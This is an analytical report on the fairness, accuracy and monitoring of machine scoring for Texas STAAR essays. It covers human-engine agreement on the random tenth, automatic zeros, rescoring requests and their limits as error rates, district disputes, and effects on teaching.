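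A prompted model is a limited check on human raters. It hasn't learned from their scores, so if it scores group B higher than they do, that is a reason to investigate the raters. But if its scores match theirs, the match may only reflect a shared bias toward the formal style that dominates published text.

### Reducing a gap

When the engine causes a gap between groups, its developers can remove a feature that contributes to it, provided that the feature is not part of the construct. They can also train the engine with a penalty for group gaps as well as for errors. Johnson and McCaffrey did this for the third reading question, and a strong penalty removed much of the unfairness while lowering PRMSE only from .62 to .60. They still suggest that it might be best not to use the engine on that question, because .60 is low.

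They also warn that penalties adjust the weights without regard to what the features mean, and that removing gaps between language groups could create gaps between men and women. Adding .12 to every score in the disadvantaged group would be worse, because identical essays from different groups would get different scores, and it would also raise the scores of group members whose writing the engine had never scored too low.

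A testing body can compare only the groups it has recorded. The public benchmark in The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* has about 24,000 essays and records race, gender, English-learner status and economic disadvantage, which is more than many programmes record about their candidates. An engine may still penalise dyslexic students, or students whose teachers taught an unusual essay structure, and comparisons by race or gender may not reveal it. Averages can also hide opposite errors within a group. If an engine overscores Spanish speakers from Madrid by .2 and underscores an equal number from rural Guatemala by .2, the average error for the two groups combined will be zero.

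## Evidence from tests already scored by machine

Researchers usually compare groups, run experiments and measure agreement using responses collected before the engine's scores counted. Responses change once the scores count, because students try harder when they must pass to graduate and teachers learn what the engine rewards. The candidates also differ from year to year, and anyone who distrusts a score can challenge it. Live testing therefore provides evidence that earlier studies cannot, although some of it comes from people with a stake in the result.

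Texas has an unusually full public record of automated scoring. Students in grades 3 to 8 and in two high-school English courses take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) in reading and writing, and since a redesign in 2023 each of these tests has included an essay. The Texas Education Agency estimated that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the agency began using a scoring engine in December 2023.

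The agency first tested the engine on spring 2023 answers that humans had already scored. According to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional education centres, the engine met the agency's criteria overall, and the study also examined five groups of students. But because the students wrote their answers before the state announced machine scoring in September 2023, the study could not show how students write when they expect a machine to score their work.

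### How Texas scores an answer

Each reading test has one essay and two short answers. Raters give the essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as grammar. The reported score is the sum of two ratings, so it runs from 0 to 10. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state scored 9.7 million answers that spring:

1. The engine gives an automatic zero to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers written mainly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that are at least 80 per cent copied from the passage or the question. These answers do not go to a human scorer.
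2. Humans score a random tenth of the remaining answers without seeing the engine's scores.
3. Humans also score answers with unfamiliar vocabulary or odd scores, and those on which the engine is least confident. A separate model estimates this confidence by predicting whether the engine's score will match the human one.
4. A few days after testing ends, the developers retrain the engine on the human scores that have come in from the random tenth. The retrained engine rescores every answer, and humans score any that it newly flags.
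5. Where an answer has both a human and an engine score, the human score counts.

In spring 2024 the developers retrained the engine for each essay question on a sample of between 2,515 and 8,144 essays from that year's students. This is a good way to handle changing populations, because the engine learns from essays that students wrote under live conditions. State officials stress, accurately, that the engine does not "learn" from one answer to the next, unlike, they say, generative AI, but this could give the impression that the program never changes.

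The agency calls the system hybrid, but each answer gets either the engine's score or a human's. In spring 2024 the engine alone scored about 72 per cent of answers. If that share applied independently to each of a student's three answers, 37 per cent of students would have had no human score on any of them. Humans score all answers written in Spanish for the Spanish version of the test, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

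### What the random tenth showed

The random tenth is the best evidence about the engine because nobody chose those answers for being doubtful. The table covers the ideas score (0 to 6) in four of the eight grades. The fifth column is an estimate of how well a second pair of raters would have agreed with the first. In grade 8, for example, two individual raters had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of .78, so two pairs should reach about 2 × .78 / (1 + .78), or .88.

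| Grade | Same score from engine and humans | Two or more points apart | QWK, engine and humans | QWK, two pairs of raters (estimate) | Zeros from humans | Zeros from engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 7% | .87 | .85 | 27% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 12% | .86 | .87 | 47% | 38% |
| 8 | 54% | 8% | .90 | .88 | 22% | 19% |
| 10 | 50% | 12% | .87 | .86 | 23% | 21% |

For both ideas and conventions, in every grade, the engine's QWK was above this estimate or within about .01 of it. The engine therefore agreed with two raters about as well as two other raters would have. Its ideas score still differed from theirs on nearly half of the essays, but this is due more to the difficulty of scoring essays consistently than to the engine.

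About 17 per cent of the sample's essays came from the set that the developers used to retrain and test the engine, which probably inflates the results a little. The separate test set is more biased, because the retraining data consisted mainly of answers on which the two raters had agreed, and such answers are easier to score. But the random tenth includes difficult essays that people would otherwise have scored because the engine's confidence was low, so the engine probably did better on the essays it scored alone.

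Results on the low-confidence essays show that this filter works. The engine's ideas scores matched the human ones on between 33 and 50 per cent of them. Raters also agreed with each other less on those essays, with an average QWK .27 lower than on the random tenth. Part of that drop arises because the filter selects borderline essays, whose scores vary less.

The agency also checked the engine's scores for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, poorer students and students still learning English. It allowed a standardised mean difference (SMD) of up to .15 in each group, rather than the usual group limit of .10. Under the .10 limit, one third-grade reading question would fail for every group because the engine scored it more generously than the raters did. The engine gave White third-graders conventions scores .15 standard deviations lower than the raters did, compared with .09 lower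 for Black and .08 lower for Latino third-graders. Its scores on that trait were less spread out than the raters', so some of this difference may come from the engine pulling high scores towards the middle.

### The rise in zeros

The number of essays scored zero spiked in the first round of machine scoring, in December 2023. School leaders suspected the scoring engine was the cause. The agency replied that many of those students were retaking the test and that the rubric had changed. It told NBC DFW that any attempt at an answer earned some credit under the old rubric, but an off-topic answer now gets a zero even if its grammar is perfect.

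The spring 2024 figures support the agency on one point. In all eight grades, human raters gave more zeros for ideas than the engine did on the same essays, so these essays would probably have received more zeros if humans had scored everything that spring. This does not settle what happened in December, when the candidates were different.

It also leaves out the automatic zeros, which went to about 10 per cent of all essays and about 16 per cent of third-grade essays. Most of these essays were very short, and few people would object to their zeros. The rule on copying is more doubtful. A human scorer has a code for an essay that "lacks any original writing", but the engine gives a zero when 80 per cent of the text matches the source. An eight-year-old who quotes most of a passage and adds two good sentences might get a zero under this rule when a human scorer would have given some credit.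 The random tenth does not show how often this happens, because the state draws it only from essays without an automatic zero.

### Why rescoring requests give no error rate

A district can ask for a person to rescore an answer if the district or a parent doubts the score. Statewide requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026. Menchaca reports that computers had originally given 58 per cent of those scores and people the other 42 per cent.

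The engine scores most of the answers, but the published figures don't include how many of the requests concerned its scores, so they don't establish that it made most of the mistakes. The table shows what the 2026 totals would imply under three assumptions.

| Share of requests that concerned engine scores | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
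| 75% | 16% | 35% |

If the engine's share of the requests matched its share of the scoring, about three-quarters, human scores would have risen about twice as often as the engine's. That would not show that people score worse, because the state sends them the answers that are hardest to score.

Ordinary disagreement between the engine and the raters would also produce many increases. On the random tenth, they gave different scores to about 46 per cent of essays for ideas and 42 per cent for conventions, and their averages were close. If the differences are equally likely to go either way and are unrelated across the two traits, about 31 per cent of essays chosen at random would come back with a higher total, and about 31 per cent with a lower one. For the short answers, about 2 per cent would rise on the one-point questions and 11 per cent on the two-point ones. The overall rate of increases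 was 21 per cent in 2026 and, by late July, 28 per cent in 2025, which can occur without an unusual number of engine errors.

The agency never lowers a score on review, so nobody sees the decreases. If a district asked for every essay to be rescored under this rule, its average would rise by roughly 0.4 points out of 10 even if the engine were unbiased.

The agency's preferred figure has the opposite fault. The agency points out that the reviews changed less than .5 per cent of all written answers on the 2026 reading tests, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This calculation treats every answer that nobody rechecked as correctly scored.

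### The districts' case and the agency's

Dallas has pressed the complaint hardest. It submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35 per cent received higher scores. In 2024, about 43 per cent of the answers it submitted did. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), in The Dallas Morning News, quotes the district's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, as saying that "one time may be an outlier" but that two times is a pattern. Dallas says that it alone sought reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, more than the statewide total for spring reading tests, so the two figures must count different things.

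Rates of 35 or 43 per cent are close to what ordinary disagreement would produce when a district picks the scores that look too low. In third grade, however, 85 per cent of the roughly 450 tests that Dallas submitted in 2025 came back with higher scores, and in nearly 40 per cent of cases the score rose by 4 points or more out of 10. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 per cent of third-grade submissions. On the random tenth in 2024, the engine and raters differed by two or more points on either trait for only about 7 per cent of third-grade essays, so changes of 4 points on the total should be rare.

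Selection could explain part of this if, for example, a district submitted only the zeros of children who read well. But a zero could also become a 4 because an automatic rule had rejected an essay that deserved some credit, and third-graders were the most likely to receive automatic zeros in 2024. The agency could test this second explanation by having people score a few thousand essays that received automatic zeros.

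Third-grade scores were still odd in 2026. *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* (Cave, 2026), written for a teachers' association, reports that about half of the students got zero on the essay and none got 9 or 10. Cave suspects the prompt, the rubric or the machine scoring. In 2024, raters gave 16 per cent of third-graders full marks for conventions, while the engine gave full marks to only 9 per cent. If raters gave a noticeable number of 9s and 10s on the random tenth they scored in 2026, the engine is at fault. If they also gave none, the cause is the question, the rubric or weak writing among Texas third-graders.

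The agency says that writing scores naturally vary and that districts submit only the tests whose scores are most likely to rise. Several districts nevertheless objected to machine scoring as part of a lawsuit against the state's education commissioner, which they lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

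Brister was correct about a single rescore. But the agency could find out whether the engine or the first rescore was right more often by giving 500 disputed essays to four independent raters who see neither earlier score. If the engine's score were usually closer to the four raters' average, the appeals would mostly be changing scores that were already sound. If the first rescore were usually closer, the results would support the districts.

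### What a point is worth

A few points can matter a great deal to individual students. Dallas submitted tests from 59 students at one high school, and seven of them went from failing English to passing. Some avoided a remedial class, one stayed in a basketball period, and another could take an extra advanced course. The corrections arrived weeks after the school year ended.

Access to rescoring is uneven. A request costs $50 if the score doesn't change, and the school's principal doubted that many families there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the money. A district that pays for requests can raise its students' scores, while equally good students elsewhere keep the lower ones. If the state charged for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts would pay about $2.6 million.

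Texas also uses the scores in the A to F ratings it gives schools and districts, and repeated low ratings can lead the state to replace an elected school board. Dallas estimated that rescoring in 2026 lifted one campus from a D to a C and four from a C to a B before the state published the ratings, according to *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary on the AI site Bot Mutiny. In Arlington, 38 campuses gained in December 2025, and some went from an F to a D, The Austin Chronicle reports. Random errors largely cancel out across a school, but gains from appeals do not, because appeals can only raise scores. Part of a school's rating therefore now depends on how hard its district appeals.

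In September 2026 the state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, which raised the ratings of nine campuses and five districts. This change did not involve the essay engine. The original rules for scoring answers of a word, phrase or number had been too strict, and the Texas Tribune explains that experts had reviewed such answers and decided, for example, to accept "ferst" for "first". The correction changed far more scores than the roughly 7,700 engine scores that the state raised on appeal. The state found the problem itself, through a routine review of 1.6 million tests.

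In December 2025, Texas began automatically rescoring essays by students whose total was one point short of the next performance level. *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, a bulletin to districts (Texas Education Agency, 2026), explains that the agency started ahead of a state law, House Bill 8, which requires certain reading tests to be rescored by hand without a request from the 2027–28 school year.

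Automatically giving responses just below the passing line to a human rescorer puts human effort where an error does the most damage. It is also free, so poorer families benefit as much as others. But students just above the line don't get a second reading. If automatic rescoring can only raise scores, as with rescoring on request, perhaps a quarter to a third of the students just below the line will pass through ordinary disagreement between scorers alone. Nobody will drop below the line, so the pass rate will rise even if nobody writes better.

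The automatic rescores could also provide much better evidence than the rescores that districts request, because a rule selects the essays. Districts already receive each student's old and new scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports*. Statewide totals would show how often each kind of score changes if they separated first scores given by the engine from those given by humans and included any second readings that were lower.

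### Other ways to divide the work

England's regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the only marker, so it would not accept the Texas arrangement, in which most answers are marked only by machine. Its January 2026 working paper found no general case for the validity of AI marking but was more favourable to using AI for quality assurance, where a machine's mark might prompt a second look at a human's mark.

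English exam boards could make up for their lack of scored training answers by retraining an engine on live answers. Examiners could mark the first few thousand scripts, and developers could then train the engine on those marks within days. The boards would still need human markers and a reliable way to convert handwriting to text.

TOEFL now relies on its engine's scores too. An applicant who gets a low score therefore has as much reason as a Texas parent to want to know what share of responses human raters also score, and how often those raters disagree with the engine.

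### Monitoring a live engine

The random tenth in Texas is large enough to detect a shift of .02 points in the average gap between engine and human ideas scores. It includes about 36,000 essays per question, so the standard error of that average is about .005 points. The state receives daily reports on agreement and routing. The agency says it pauses scoring, retrains the engine and rescores every affected answer if the engine does not match human scoring well enough.

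The weak point is that human scores arrive slowly, which limits the usefulness of the daily reports. When the developers retrained the engine in spring 2024, they had usable human scores for only 17 per cent of the essays in the random tenth, and for 6 per cent in grade 10. The agency wants the scores sooner so that it can retrain the engine earlier in the testing period.

A random sample also can't detect drift in the raters. Texas retrains its engine on each year's human scores, so if the raters become stricter, the engine will too, and agreement between them will stay high. Rescoring a fixed set of essays with the engine is less useful, because the state normally releases its questions after use and trains an engine for each new one. Texas would learn more by having its raters rescore a few thousand of last year's essays.

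The rules for sending answers to human scorers also need checking. Experts gave zeros to between 97 and 100 per cent of the answers that the engine flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, and the agency is considering whether to stop sending such answers to people, which would save thousands of readings. But on one third-grade reading question, about 1 per cent of 12,618 flagged answers earned credit, so about 126 children could have lost marks. The engine's flag for unusual scores is more clearly worth keeping, since experts gave the essays it flagged everything from zero to full marks.

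### Effects on teaching and test preparation

There is much less evidence on teaching than on scores, and most of it is anecdotal. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, tells her students that a machine will score their state essays and has used AI to score a practice essay to show them how a machine responds. She told The Austin Chronicle that she would still rather receive unpolished work than an essay written by AI. A former scorer for the state worried that the engine would mark down unusual, flowery writing. The engine sends essays with unfamiliar words to human scorers, but it might not flag one with an original structure and ordinary vocabulary.

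Some complaints about how the tests affect teaching would apply even if humans scored every essay. Laura Henry, a Houston-area English teacher, said that the tests push schools towards one kind of evidence-based essay and leave too little time for other kinds of writing and for rewriting, according to ABC13's *TEA releases latest round of scores showing mixed results in Houston area*.

Researchers could separate the effects of the new test from those of machine scoring better in Texas than in most places. The new essays began in spring 2023 with human scoring, and machine scoring followed in December, but only for answers in English. Researchers could compare a few thousand essays each in English and Spanish from 2023 and from later years, measuring how often students use stock openings or the same plan. If essays became more formulaic in both languages, the test itself is the likelier cause.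 If they did so only in English, teachers and students are probably adapting to the machine. The comparison would work only in grades 3 to 5, where the state offers the Spanish test, and researchers would have to allow for differences between the students who take each version.
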